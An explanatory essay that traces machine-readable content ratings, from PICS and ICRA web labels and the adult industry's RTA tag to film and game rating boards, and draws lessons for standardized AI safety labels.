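# What past content rating regimes teach about standardized AI safety labels

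## What is a machine-readable content rating?

A content rating is a standard statement about what a work contains or whom it suits, such as the PG-13 on a film poster. American film studios adopted a shared rating scale in 1968, and computer games, television programmes, websites and phone apps later got their own. Most of these ratings are for people to read. A machine-readable rating follows a fixed format, so that a browser, a television set or an app store can act on it without a person reading it. Governments and companies now want labels on AI too, such as marks on generated pictures, severity codes on chatbot answers and grades for whole models.

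Every rating system has the same parts, whether or not a machine reads the result. A rater chooses from a vocabulary, which is the list of categories and levels that a rating may use, and applies it to a work. The rating then needs a format and a way of reaching its audience. Reader software detects the label and carries out a policy, set by somebody, on what to block and for whom. In American cinemas, the label and the restriction are hard to tell apart because many cinemas do not show unrated films, as Resnick (1999) pointed out in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*. Paul Resnick had helped to design a system that separated them, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a web standard of 1995–96. PICS is a useful example because its designers specified each part separately.

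### An alternative to a ban

PICS grew out of a fight over legislation. In 1995, governments in several countries, including the United States, were considering limits on what people could publish online, usually to protect children. Internet providers feared liability for content that passed through their networks. *The Recreational Software Advisory Council*, a 1996 business case study, predicted that liable providers would either leave the industry or severely restrict their customers' speech. In July 1995, Microsoft, Netscape and Progressive Networks formed a group to develop tools for parents as an alternative to legislation. They then merged it with a project at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's announcement of 11 September, *Industry and Academia Join Forces to Develop Platform for Internet Content Selection* (1995), named more than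 twenty participants, including Apple, AT&T and the children's channel Nickelodeon.

In February 1996, Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet. At the end of that month, Microsoft announced that it would build a ratings filter into its browser. It was also one of some thirty businesses and organisations challenging the Act in court (Lewis, 1996, *Microsoft Backs Ratings System for Internet*, New York Times). The filter helped the court challenge, because a ban was harder to justify if parents seemed able to block indecent material themselves. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997.

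Apart from commercial interest, there was a decent argument for controlling content where it is received. A page published in one country reaches readers under another country's laws, and the same page may suit an adult but not an eight-year-old. Resnick argued that any decision made at the source will be wrong for some of the audience.

### A format without a vocabulary

Before PICS, a firm that sold filtering software also had to rate websites itself, because no two products could read each other's labels. PICS supplied a common label format but did not prescribe the vocabulary. Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, compared this to a rule that sets the position and typeface of a package label but not its wording. A parent could then use software from one company with labels from another. A church could rate websites without writing any code, and a software company could avoid arguments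 about values. The designers also doubted that one set of categories would ever satisfy every culture, and requiring agreement on categories first might have delayed the standard for a long time.

*Rating Services and Rating Systems (and Their Machine Readable Descriptions)* (Miller, Resnick and Singer, 1996) specifies a description file that lets software interpret a rating vocabulary its programmers have never seen. Each rating service publishes a file listing its categories, a short code for each, the permitted values, and a name and perhaps an icon for each value. A browser can build its own settings screen from this file. The specification allows fractional values so that a service can add a rating between two existing ones without replacing old labels. For example, if PG is 2 and R is 3, PG-13, which the film industry introduced later, can be 2.5.

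PICS also left open who did the rating. Self-labelling, in which publishers rated their own material, suited the volume of the web. But some publishers would refuse and others would lie, so PICS allowed third-party labels, which anyone could issue for anyone else's page. Reader software could get these labels from a label bureau, a web server that supplied only labels. It sent the bureau a page's address and the name of a rating service, and got back that service's label if one existed. The publisher played no part, so in Resnick and Miller's example, the Simon Wiesenthal Center could label neo-Nazi sites without the neo-Nazis' cooperation.

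Resnick compared a third-party label to a newspaper review. He conceded that an organisation whose labels many people used for filtering could give low ratings to its commercial or political rivals, and he proposed scrutiny and competition among labellers as the remedy. This did not reassure all civil liberties groups, and the dispute over whether PICS was a tool of censorship lasted for years.

### One label, field by field

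The vocabulary that Microsoft chose came from the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), a non-profit body that the software trade had founded in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent computer games. Its internet version, RSACi, has four categories with five levels each. In condensed form:

| Level | Language | Nudity | Sex | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless slang | None, and no revealing clothes | Romance only | Minor conflict, some damage to things |
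| 1 | Mild swearing | Revealing clothes | Passionate kissing | Creatures hurt or killed |
| 2 | Stronger swearing, non-sexual words for body parts | Partial | Touching while clothed | People hurt or killed, a little blood |
| 3 | Vulgar language, obscene gestures | Frontal, non-sexual | Sexual activity, not explicit | People hurt or killed, with gore |
| 4 | Crude or explicit sexual references | Frontal and provocative | Explicit activity, sex crimes | Gratuitous violence, torture, rape |

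An RSAC rating does not include ages. RSAC's *Recreational Software Advisory Council Launches Objective, Content-Labeling Advisory System for the Internet* (1996) named the nutrition panel on food packaging as the model for a label that gives the contents and leaves parents to decide who should consume them. Film ratings instead give an age group and little information about the contents. RSAC's system is only partly objective, despite RSAC's description of it. Two people can agree on whether there is blood on the screen and still disagree about whether the violence is gratuitous or the nudity provocative, and both judgements separate a 3 from a 4.

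Most PICS labels in print are specimens from manuals. One that comes closer to real use is in a template that a webmaster with the screen name rev-bob shared on a W3C mailing list. With the two addresses replaced by words, its site-wide label comes out like this:

```
(PICS-1.1 "RSAC's web address" l
   gen true
   comment "RSACi North America Server"
   by "webmaster's e-mail address"
   on "2000.01.01T12:00-500"
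   r (n 0 s 0 v 0 l 4))
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `PICS-1.1` | Version of the format |
| RSAC's web address | Whose vocabulary the numbers belong to |
| `l` | Short for "labels": the label proper starts here |
| `gen true` | Generic, covering a whole site or directory; `gen false` covers a single page |
| `comment` | A note for human readers, with no effect on software |
| `by` | The person responsible for the rating |
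| `on` | Date and time of the rating |
| `r (n 0 s 0 v 0 l 4)` | The ratings: nudity 0, sex 0, violence 0, language 4 |

So the site as a whole is rated as having no nudity, sex or violence worth mentioning, but the strongest level of language. The template also puts a second label on each page, with four numbers for that page alone. Krauskopf, Miller and colleagues (1996) wrote in *PICS Label Distribution*, a draft of the label syntax, that a page's own label should take precedence. But they warned that software may make its decision before it has seen the page's label, so a publisher should issue a site-wide label only if it fits every page on the site. The 4 for language is presumably a worst case.

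The label has two errors under that draft. It doesn't specify which part of the site it covers, as a generic label must, and the time zone at the end of the date has three digits instead of four. People make mistakes like these when they edit code by hand, and PICS relied on many people doing so.

Other fields were optional: an expiry date, a digital fingerprint of the page to reveal any change made after the rating, and a digital signature to prove that the named service had issued the label. According to *The Recreational Software Advisory Council*, RSACi offered neither fingerprints nor signatures in 1996, and the browser companies had declined to check signatures anyway, so browsers accepted the four numbers without verification.

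### From the publisher to the parent

Webmasters could get an RSACi label for free by filling in a questionnaire on RSAC's website about the sex, nudity, violence and language on their own site. RSAC's server worked out the four numbers and sent back a line of code, which the webmaster pasted into the hidden header of the page. Webmasters could rate pages separately. RSAC's director, Stephen Balkam, said this would let a high school student read Playboy's 1976 interview with Jimmy Carter without getting the February Playmate.

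A label could be delivered in three ways. The simplest was to put it in the page header, but W3C's *Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS)*, the standard's home page, warned that this worked only for web pages. Images and videos had no place for it. The web server could instead send the label just ahead of the file, whatever its type. The third way was a label bureau.

Internet Explorer had PICS controls from August 1996, and at the end of the following year Microsoft (1997) still described it as the only browser with parental controls. Microsoft's *Internet Ratings* (1998), a page for developers, describes what happened when a child typed an address. If the controls were on, the browser looked up the address in a list stored on the computer and then with any third-party source the family had installed. Meanwhile, it searched the incoming page for a label. Versions 3 and 4 also checked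 the site's home page for a site-wide label. The browser then compared what it found with the parent's limits. It used the publisher's label only if neither the stored list nor the third-party source had rated the page.

Parents set limits in a settings window called Content Advisor. In version 4, according to the help page *To adjust the types of content that others can see*, the parent typed a password, picked a category and moved a slider, then did the same for the next category. Rev-bob's page has a site-wide language rating of 4, so it appears if the language slider is at 4. If the slider is at 2, the browser shows a refusal, which a parent at the keyboard can override.

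Another setting, a tick box, controlled access to pages that had no label. *To allow others to view unrated content* gives its wording as "Users can see sites that have no rating". Leaving the box empty limited a child to labelled sites, while ticking it let publishers avoid the filter by not labelling their pages. When few sites have labels, this setting determines more of what a child can see than the four sliders do. Microsoft told developers that a rating system is useful only if the browser refuses unrated sites.

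### What became of PICS

In March 1996 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, predicted that most systems for controlling access would be based on PICS within a year (MIT News, *Personal rating system available on Web*, 1996). W3C made the PICS format for rating services an official recommendation that October. In 1999 RSAC became the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which drew up a larger vocabulary. Only a small part of the web ever used it, and ICRA gave up its rating system in 2010. By then PICS had been replaced by the Protocol for Web Description Resources (POWDER), a more general way of attaching descriptions to groups of web pages. Archer (2008), who worked for ICRA, had expected the replacement within twelve months, but it took about eighteen. Nobody is actively developing POWDER now.

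The change of vocabulary caused a small failure that shows a drawback of leaving vocabularies open. Microsoft's web server software could label a site in RSACi terms, which Internet Explorer 6 could read, but Internet Explorer 7 read ICRA's vocabulary instead. Microsoft's *How to get content rating to work with Internet Information Server 6.0* explains that a site whose owner had marked everything as safe loaded normally in the older browser, while the newer one asked visitors for the supervisor's password. The format had not changed, but the newer browser no longer had the list that defined what the numbers meant.

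### Who does what

Interest in the design has returned with new laws on children's access to the internet. In October 2025, W3C and the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards, held a workshop on age restrictions. *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2026), published in June 2026 as RFC 9998, records what participants said and sets no standard, but it includes a useful list of four roles. The rater decides whether material needs an age restriction, and for which ages. The policy selector decides which rules apply to a given user. The verifier establishes whether that user is within the age range, and the enforcer blocks anyone who is not.

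In a home with Internet Explorer in 1997, the webmaster or a third-party labeller was the rater and the browser was the enforcer. The parent selected the policy and was also the verifier, already knowing the child's age. RSACi raters did not assign ages, as raters do in RFC 9998. In the arrangement that Nottingham and Thomson describe as typical today, the parent has no role. The website rates its own material, selects the policy, sends the visitor to an outside company for an age check, and then admits or blocks them.

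The "verifier" checks the person. None of the four roles includes checking whether the rating is true, although participants listed an appeal mechanism for wrongly labelled content as a desirable feature.

### Three things called AI labels

People now use "AI label" for at least three different things, and only one of them is much like an RSACi label.

A provenance mark is metadata or a watermark that identifies where content came from, for example that an AI model generated a picture. C2PA, an industry standard for such metadata, is the best-known format. The mark doesn't indicate whether content is harmful, because origin and harm vary independently. A parent who blocked everything marked as AI-generated would block an AI drawing of a kitten but not a genuine photograph of a massacre. The mark may still be useful to somebody who wants to know whether an event took place. PICS could easily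 have included it as one more category with the values 0 and 1. Resnick and Miller expected vocabularies for copyright, privacy and reputation to appear alongside the ones for blocking.

A hazard annotation, which is closely related to a content rating, labels the kind of harmful material in an AI output and its severity. "Self-harm, level 2" on a chatbot's answer has the same form as `v 2` on a web page, and software can compare either label with a limit. A webmaster could rate a finished page by filling in a questionnaire, but a chatbot writes each answer for one user when they ask, so a program has to rate the text before any person has read it.

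A system grade is a rating of a whole AI product or model, based on tests of a sample of its outputs. It is closer to a grade for a film studio than to one for a film. PICS had something similar in the generic label, which covered every page under one address. Krauskopf and colleagues wanted publishers to use it only when they were certain that it fitted all of those pages. Nobody can be certain of that for a model that composes a new answer to each prompt. A good grade means the model did well on the answers the testers checked, but it may still answer a user's next question badly.

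## Why did so few websites label themselves?

Very few publishers labelled their websites, even though labels were free. *ICRAfail* (Archer, 2009) is the fullest account of the failure. Its author, Phil Archer, ran the technical side of ICRA from 2000 until ICRA made him redundant in 2008, and he accepts a share of the blame. He wrote partly from memory, and outsiders can check few of his figures. He also disclosed that his employer at the time of writing sold automated monitoring of the kind he recommends.

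### What ICRA tried to build

In the late 1990s RSAC had a single employee and was close to folding. The European Commission then paid for a project, with help from the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany, that created ICRA to replace it. ICRA replaced RSACi's five-level scales with 46 yes-or-no statements, such as whether a site contained gambling. Publishers were to answer each one, and parents could choose which to allow or block.

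ICRA knew that 46 choices were too many for most parents. It wanted organisations that parents already trusted, such as child welfare groups and religious bodies, to publish ready-made filter settings, called templates. Very few did. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, produced one, and an academic produced another that blocked only sites showing people smoking. The national film classification bodies were incredulous at the idea, because a template would have their name on it and they would be severely criticised if it let through a single bad site or blocked a good one.

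The browser makers didn't help much either. Microsoft never updated Internet Explorer's Content Advisor to suit the new yes-or-no labels. In 2006 it decided to keep Content Advisor in version 7 and asked ICRA for a new vocabulary file. It also asked whether anyone at ICRA knew how the filter worked, because everyone who had worked on it had left Microsoft.

So ICRA, a small non-profit, had to supply its own filter. Two member companies each gave about £30,000 for a program called ICRAfilter, which was far too little. It had no templates, so users had to go through all 46 terms one by one. The program also clashed with other software, and more than one person had to reformat a hard drive to remove it. Its successor, ICRAplus, had EU funding and a better design. Other companies' filters would plug into it, analyse each unlabelled page and pass on the result as if it were an ICRA label. But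 ICRAplus had many of the same faults, and ICRA withdrew it in December 2007.

### How many sites had labels?

People constantly asked ICRA's staff how many sites had labels. Staff usually answered that about a hundred people a day used the label generator and, if pressed, that the database held around 100,000 sites. Both statements were true, but only a fraction of the people who generated a label ever put it on their site, and many of those soon removed it. ICRA could not crawl the web to count the labelled sites. In a later talk, *Experiences from the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA)* (2010), Archer said he would be surprised if the number ever reached 10,000, which he called his "personal best guess".

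There seems to be no independent count of ICRA labels. The closest available figure is for RSAC. In June 1997 a British minister told Parliament that 1,419 UK sites made up about 7% of all sites rated with RSAC (Hansard, 1997), which implies about 20,000 worldwide. The minister's figures came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British industry body. If the foundation took them from RSAC's own register, they have the same weakness as ICRA's figure of 100,000.

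Most of the companies on ICRA's own board never labelled their sites, although the subject came up at nearly every board meeting that Archer attended. Each representative would promise to see what could be done. Senior engineers at these companies told Archer that labelling was possible but that somebody else had to approve it, and then he heard no more. A change to a famous company's website, even an invisible one, needed the backing of someone more senior than the company's representative on the board. Outsiders noticed, and asked why they should label their sites if ICRA's members didn't.

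### All or nothing

Any filter that relies on labels has to either block all unlabelled pages or allow them all, as Content Advisor did with its tick box. Archer thinks this was a deeper flaw in the whole approach. He called it the approach's "Achilles Heel" in *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, a paper for the 2025 workshop on age restrictions.

An invented example shows how bad the choice is. Suppose a child's internet consists of 10,000 pages, of which 500 are harmful and 9,500 are harmless. Publishers have accurately labelled 2% of each group, or 10 harmful pages and 190 harmless ones.

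| Pages with labels | What the filter does with the rest | Harmful pages blocked (of 500) | Harmless pages blocked (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of both groups | Blocks them | 500 | 9,310 |
| 2% of both groups | Allows them | 10 | 0 |
| 60% of harmful pages, no harmless ones | Allows them | 300 | 0 |

If the parent blocks unlabelled pages, the child is safe but cannot reach 98% of the harmless internet. If the parent allows them, the filter blocks 10 harmful pages and lets 490 others through. Better categories or more honest publishers would not change either result.

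Because so few sites had labels, owners also had little reason to add one. The owner of a gardening site would gain from a label only if some families blocked unlabelled pages, since everyone else could see the site anyway. But families wouldn't block unlabelled pages while so few harmless sites had labels. ICRA hoped to reach a critical mass by persuading the top 100 websites to label, since a small number of websites get most of the traffic. If they had, a family that mainly used those sites might have put up with losing the rest, but ICRA never came close to that goal.

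Filter companies could have rated the unlabelled sites themselves, but rating so many requires software that classifies pages automatically. As Archer pointed out, a company with that software may as well use it for every site and ignore the labels. A few small companies did read ICRA labels, but too few sites had them for the large companies to take much notice.

In the last row of the table, the harmless sites do nothing, and 60% of the harmful ones carry an "adults only" tag. The filter stops 300 harmful pages and no harmless ones. That takes 300 tags, only 100 more than the 200 labels in the other two rows, so most of the improvement comes from which sites carry them. The system also doesn't need a critical mass, because each tag blocks a page regardless of what other sites do.

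### The adult industry's tag

This is roughly how the Restricted to Adults (RTA) tag works. The American adult industry devised it with ASACP, a child protection group that works with adult sites. The tag has only one value, and it looks the same on every page that carries it:

```
<meta name="RATING" content="RTA-5042-1996-1400-1577-RTA" />
```

The digits don't mean anything. They only make the string longer, which gives filters more to search for.

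Adult sites had always been much more willing to label than other sites, even with ICRA's label, but some disliked how detailed it was. They had to state, for example, whether they carried material posted by users, and answering accurately was a nuisance. They also had a political reason to create their own label. In the mid-2000s, supporters of a proposed .xxx domain for pornography argued, among other things, that it would increase labelling. The Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade association, feared that compulsory labels would follow, and then a rule confining all adult material to .xxx. A voluntary tag that adult sites actually used gave the industry a useful argument against such measures. Archer concluded that the industry had designed the tag to meet its own political needs, and that the tag met them very well.

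Adult sites still have commercial reasons to label themselves. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote in *Using Internet Standards to Keep Kids Away from Adult Content Online* that most are happy to do so because the tag is cheap and easy and an audience of children brings legal trouble. They also lose little by using it, since the visitors it turns away are mostly children, or people at work, where the network blocks such sites anyway.

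Filter makers had good reasons to read the tag. Looking for one fixed string takes almost no effort. Few sites would falsely call themselves pornographic, so a filter can block a tagged page without much further checking, whereas a claim to be harmless would need checking. These companies classify pages automatically anyway, so a missing tag does them no harm. Google's search filter also treats the tag as a sign of explicit content.

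Unlike ICRA's labels, the RTA tag has been counted independently. For *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) downloaded the home pages of 780,391 popular websites in August 2025, connecting from each of three American states. They found the tag on 5,230 sites from New York, 5,516 from Texas and 5,788 from Georgia, or about 0.7% of the total each time. That may well be fewer than the number of sites that once had ICRA labels, although the study covered only the home pages of popular sites. RTA's advantage is that its tags are on the sites that parents want to block.

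Nobody knows what share of all adult sites that is, and the 60% in the table is only an illustration. The tag isn't universal. In Georgia the researchers found 123 untagged sites that used an outside company to check visitors' ages and that a commercial classification service listed as adult. Even at 60%, a tag would protect a child who stumbles on pornography far better than it would stop a teenager looking for it, because the teenager needs only one of the 200 untagged pages.

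Site operators are much less willing to adopt measures that hurt their business. Georgia and Texas require adult sites to verify visitors' ages, but Minocha and colleagues detected age checks on only about 14% of the tagged sites there. The real share is probably higher, because their software missed 16 of the 48 sites with checks that they found when they went through 200 tagged sites by hand. Going by the hand count, about three quarters of tagged sites still have no check. These sites have already declared that they are for adults, so the missing checks can't be explained by operators not knowing what they publish. An age check drives visitors away, and Pornhub's traffic has "cratered" where the law requires one, according to Biometric Update's *Aylo continues to argue site-level age verification is ineffective*.

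### Other explanations

ICRA's tools were bad enough to be a plausible cause of its failure, though its awful filters probably did more damage than its label generator. Anyone who wanted to see what a label was good for had to install a filter. One organisation asked a group of parents to try the system, and Archer remembers the meeting where he heard the results as one he never wants to repeat. Adding a label was also hard for most amateur webmasters, who used visual editors and had never touched the code where it had to go. But when Archer built a form that generated labels on the user's own computer, without a visit to ICRA's website, the number of labelled sites did not rise. Lack of skill was not an obstacle for the companies on ICRA's board, which had plenty of people who could paste in a line of code. Adult sites managed to add the RTA tag, which also has to go into the code of every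 page.

Technical standards explain even less of the low uptake. PICS had limitations. For example, a label for every address beginning with www.yahoo.com did not cover search.yahoo.com or uk.yahoo.com. In 2005 ICRA moved to a newer format of its own, but hardly any software could read it and Internet Explorer 7 still needed the old one. From about the end of 2006, ICRA therefore had to ask webmasters to add two labels instead of one, which can't have encouraged labelling. But POWDER solved the problem with addresses and still found few users. The RTA tag has outlasted both PICS and POWDER, although it belongs to no recognised standard and relies on a piece of web code that was already obsolete.

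Low demand from parents is a stronger explanation. Internet providers spent heavily to offer filtered access, but customers often didn't want it even for free. Archer, a parent, used no filter except Google's SafeSearch. He believed that even if every site had a label and good templates existed, only a handful of parents would bother to use them. This is his opinion, but Nottingham and Thomson recorded that some participants in the 2025 workshop also remarked on how few parents use the controls they already have. RTA survived weak demand from parents because filter makers sell mainly to employers, who want to keep staff off adult sites, and adult publishers had their own reasons for using the tag.

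Some webmasters objected on principle. One, who went by MegaZone, told a W3C mailing list in 1997 that he refused to use rating systems, and that if he did he would rate everything "G", including his archive of sex stories, just to be contrary. There were certainly others like him, but such objections don't explain the companies that paid to belong to ICRA and then didn't label their sites.

The remaining explanation, which Archer favours, is that publishers gained nothing from labelling. The best evidence for it comes from an incentive that ICRA created by accident. For $100 a year, small firms and individuals who labelled their sites could become associate members and get a link from ICRA's website. Thousands of labelled sites linked to that website, so Google ranked it very highly, and a link from it could raise a member's own site in the search results. About 400 joined, nearly all of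 them for the link. Many were adult sites, and another child safety organisation complained about the list of members' links. ICRA then put the list behind a page that asked visitors which kinds of site they wanted to see. The list's search ranking collapsed, and most members did not renew and quickly removed their labels.

Publishers removed their labels once the benefit to them disappeared, although the vocabulary, the tools and the parents had stayed the same. The example is small, has no comparison group, and relies on Archer's account. Still, none of the other explanations predicts that publishers would remove labels they already had. The example also shows that a reward will attract publishers who don't care about the label's purpose.

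ICRA tried two other rewards, neither as valuable as the link. It set up a customised Google search that showed labels next to the results, but this had no noticeable effect on labelling. It also offered to check a label by hand and list the site in a public database for $35, and some site owners paid for this.

### The tag in Firefox

Browser makers have mostly shown little interest in ratings since Internet Explorer. When someone proposed letting web video link to child protection information, the editor of the HTML5 standard replied that parental control was the parents' job and closed the issue, as Archer recounted in *HTML 5 Issue 10904*. A user later asked Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to keep sites with the RTA tag off the new tab page. Mozilla marked the request, *Do not show websites rated for adults*, as "WONTFIX".

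Age verification laws have changed the argument about labeling. *Device-based Age Verification* (2025), by Mozilla engineer Benjamin VanderSloot, argues that age checks by websites expose private information to third parties, and that many sites unable to run them will block whole regions instead. VanderSloot proposes that websites label their content and that browsers compare the label with the device's existing record of whether the user is a child. *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, a post on the technology blog Educated Guesswork, describes the RTA tag as the most mature signal available for this purpose.

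VanderSloot then built it. Firefox 146, from late 2025, can recognise the RTA tag and a second version, defined by Google, with the value "adult". When it finds either, it replaces the page with a notice that the content is restricted and a button to go back. One setting blocks every tagged page, and the other does so only if parental controls are on in the computer's operating system. Firefox shows untagged pages as usual, as in the last row of the table. VanderSloot confirmed in the record of the change, *Add support for &lt;meta name="rating"&gt; behind a pref*, that Firefox reads only tags inside web pages. It therefore misses pictures and videos opened directly, which PICS labels in page headers also failed to cover.

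A year later, Mozilla's *Experimental features in Firefox* still lists the feature as off by default in every edition, including the one for early testing. To turn it on, a parent has to open a hidden configuration page and know what to search for. Few parents use even ordinary controls, so the feature can be protecting hardly anyone at present. It would matter more if Mozilla switched on the second setting for everyone, because families that already use the computer's parental controls would then get the feature without doing anything.

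Chrome doesn't seem to have an equivalent, and it is less clear what Safari does. Filters outside the browser may matter more. Parents can already set most children's devices to block adult websites. Most filters use lists of addresses and analyse pages as they load, as well as reading labels, so the Center for Democracy & Technology probably overstates the case when it says that this blocking depends on sites labelling themselves.

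Some people don't want browsers to read the tag. An entry in the Tor Project's tracker, *Disable restrict_to_adults for potential fingerprintability*, calls for switching the feature off in the project's privacy browser, which is based on Firefox. The worry is that a website could tell from the browser's behaviour that a visitor has restrictions in place, which would help to identify them. In a discussion among web developers, a participant named Ellie passed on the objection that a state such as Texas might declare LGBTQ material "adult" and threaten browser makers that did not censor it.

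Pornhub's owner, Aylo, supports enforcement by the device. It argued for this to the same workshop in Cooke and Bain's *Protecting Minors Online*, and has urged Apple, Google and Microsoft to support it. Aylo has an interest in this approach because it would no longer have to ask every visitor for proof of age.

Archer warned the workshop that any system relying only on voluntary labels would fail as completely as ICRA did. That is too pessimistic about the RTA tag, which he himself had called "rather successful" in 2009. Thousands of sites carry the tag, and a filter that allows unlabelled pages still blocks all of them. His warning is more convincing for scams, coercion and disinformation, which worry him more than pornography. Software can detect pornography fairly easily without a tag, and pornographers may gain from labelling their pages, whereas scammers never gain from disclosing what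 is on theirs.

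## Why did film, game and app ratings last?

Gatekeepers such as cinemas, shops and platforms can refuse unrated work, which gives publishers a reason to label it. A distributor who ignores the American film ratings may lose access to many of the country's cinemas, and a company that ignores the game ratings can't sell a disc for the Xbox in most of the world. The web never gave publishers such a reason, and a website owner who ignored ICRA lost nothing.

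### Films

From the 1930s, American studios followed the Production Code, which listed what their films could not show. By the mid-1960s they could no longer enforce it. In April 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas ordinance that classified films as suitable or unsuitable for the young. The Court found the ordinance too vague but left cities free to write clearer ones. Studios that released the same film nationwide could now face a different rule for children in every city. The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists this case, *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, among the reasons for replacing the Code.

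That autumn their trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA, now the MPA), introduced the first ratings: G, M, R and X. Its head, Jack Valenti, later said that under the system directors could film whatever they liked, but children might not be allowed to see it, in a remark reprinted in the MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018). According to *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, the nine major studios, the cinema owners' association and the association of film importers all backed the launch.

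The raters at CARA, the MPA division that runs the ratings, are parents with no other connection to the entertainment industry. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), an ordinary rater must have a child aged between five and fifteen on joining, may serve for up to seven years, and stays anonymous to protect against pressure. The raters watch the finished film, vote, discuss it and agree on a rating. Some thresholds are mechanical. A single use of one of the harsher sexual swear words as an expletive requires at least a PG-13, and a second requires an R unless two thirds of the raters vote otherwise. Most producers pay between $3,150 for a film that cost under $500,000 and $27,000 for one that cost over $75 million, according to CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings*.

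The raters see the whole film, so a distributor has little chance to mislead them. It could still cheat by sending cinemas a different cut, so CARA may keep a copy for comparison. If CARA catches a distributor doing this, the MPA and the cinema owners can suspend the distributor from the rating system for up to 90 days and revoke the film's rating, which takes every rated copy out of cinemas. The MPA also defends its trademarks on the rating symbols. In March 2026, CARA announced that Meta had agreed to limits on using the term "PG-13" for teenagers' Instagram accounts.

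MPA members must submit every film they release in American cinemas for a rating. Others can release films unrated, but many cinema chains won't show them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) noted. Cinemas can also make a rating commercially useless by avoiding films that carry it. Of almost 30,000 films rated in fifty years, only 524 received an X or its successor, NC-17, which exclude children. ArtsJournal's *MPAA more than half of all movies in the past 50 years* (2018) attributed the low number to cinemas' reluctance to show such films. A producer who gets an NC-17 can cut the film and try again for an R.

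### Two schemes for games

In 1994 the game industry faced a more direct threat. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held hearings on violent games, and a bill, the Video Game Ratings Act, gave the industry one year to produce its own ratings before Congress imposed some. The industry produced two systems. Software publishers led the creation of RSAC, whose web ratings came later. The Interactive Digital Software Association, a rival trade body, sponsored the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Martin, in *An Alternative to Government Regulation and Censorship*, described how they differed:

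| | RSAC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided the rating | The publisher's answers to a questionnaire | A rating board |
| What the label gave | Levels from 0 to 4 for violence, sex and nudity, and language | A suitable age group |
| Which games used it | Mainly computer games | Console and computer games |

A game can take a hundred hours to play, so a ratings board can't watch all of it the way film raters watch a whole film. RSAC relied on publishers' honesty, checked a sample of registered games every month, and could fine a publisher up to $10,000 for wilful misrepresentation and demand a recall. ESRB's raters watch footage of the game's strongest material, selected by the publisher, and read the publisher's written account of the rest. A publisher can still hide content from the raters, and ESRB can now fine it up to $1 million for serious concealment.

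ESRB became the standard for American games and RSAC moved on to the web, although RSAC arguably had the better label. Its label showed parents what was in the game, and anyone who followed the published method would know why a game had a 3. By Martin's count, RSAC had rated more than 500 games, including Myst and Doom II, and only two companies had asked for an appeal.

In early 1995 Wal-Mart and Toys R Us announced that they would stop selling unrated games, and other large retailers soon followed. That gave every publisher a reason to get a rating, but the retailers' policy doesn't explain why one rating body prevailed, because a rating from either body was enough.

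The consoles are a more likely explanation. Nintendo, Sega and later Sony decided which games could run on their machines, and console games used ESRB ratings. A publisher who released a game for both a console and a computer needed an ESRB rating anyway and gained little from adding another system's rating. Parents and shop assistants then had one scale to learn, which made the other even less useful.

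The ESRB had other advantages. Parents already knew age ratings from films, and a board's decision probably looked more trustworthy than a publisher's description of its own game. Lieberman had also demanded "tough, conservative standards". No study seems to have separated the effects of these causes. But parents' preferences would have worked slowly, through sales, whereas a console maker could reject a game before it reached a shop.

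Europe followed in 2003 with Pan European Game Information (PEGI), which replaced several national schemes. Publishers fill in a questionnaire about the game, and independent examiners check the answers before PEGI grants a rating of 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. PEGI can fine a publisher up to €500,000 for breaking its code. Governments also prompted this scheme, since several already regulated games or were considering it. Some later wrote PEGI's ages into law. Since 2012, it has been illegal for British shops to sell a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone below that age.

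Console makers still enforce both ESRB and PEGI ratings. *XR-017 Title Ratings*, Microsoft's current rules for Xbox publishers, requires an ESRB certificate for a disc sold in the United States and a PEGI certificate for one sold in most of Europe. Germany has its own ratings body, the USK.

### At the till

An American shop that sells a violent game to a 14-year-old usually breaks no law, so the rating stops the child only if the cashier refuses the sale. From 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tested this by sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops and cinemas without a parent. The table shows the percentage who bought each item.

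| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| R-rated cinema tickets | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Unrated DVDs of R-rated films | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 47 | 30 |
| CDs with a parental advisory label | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

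In twelve years, games went from almost the easiest of these products for a child to buy to the hardest. The label on the box hardly changed in that time, but shops changed how they sold games. By 2009, seven of the eight large retailers that the FTC questioned had tills that acted as a kind of reader software, prompting the cashier to ask for photo ID when an M-rated game was scanned. ESRB's *FTC*, a page on these results, also credits a council of retailers that works with ESRB, which sends its own mystery shoppers into stores twice a year.

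The difference between products within one chain is even more striking. In 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold an R-rated DVD to 51% of those who tried, though the two labels set roughly the same age threshold. In the previous survey, according to the FTC, Target sold games to 8% of the children, DVDs to 61% and labelled CDs to 77%. The samples are small, but the gaps are too wide to be chance, and the general character of the shop or its customers can't explain them.

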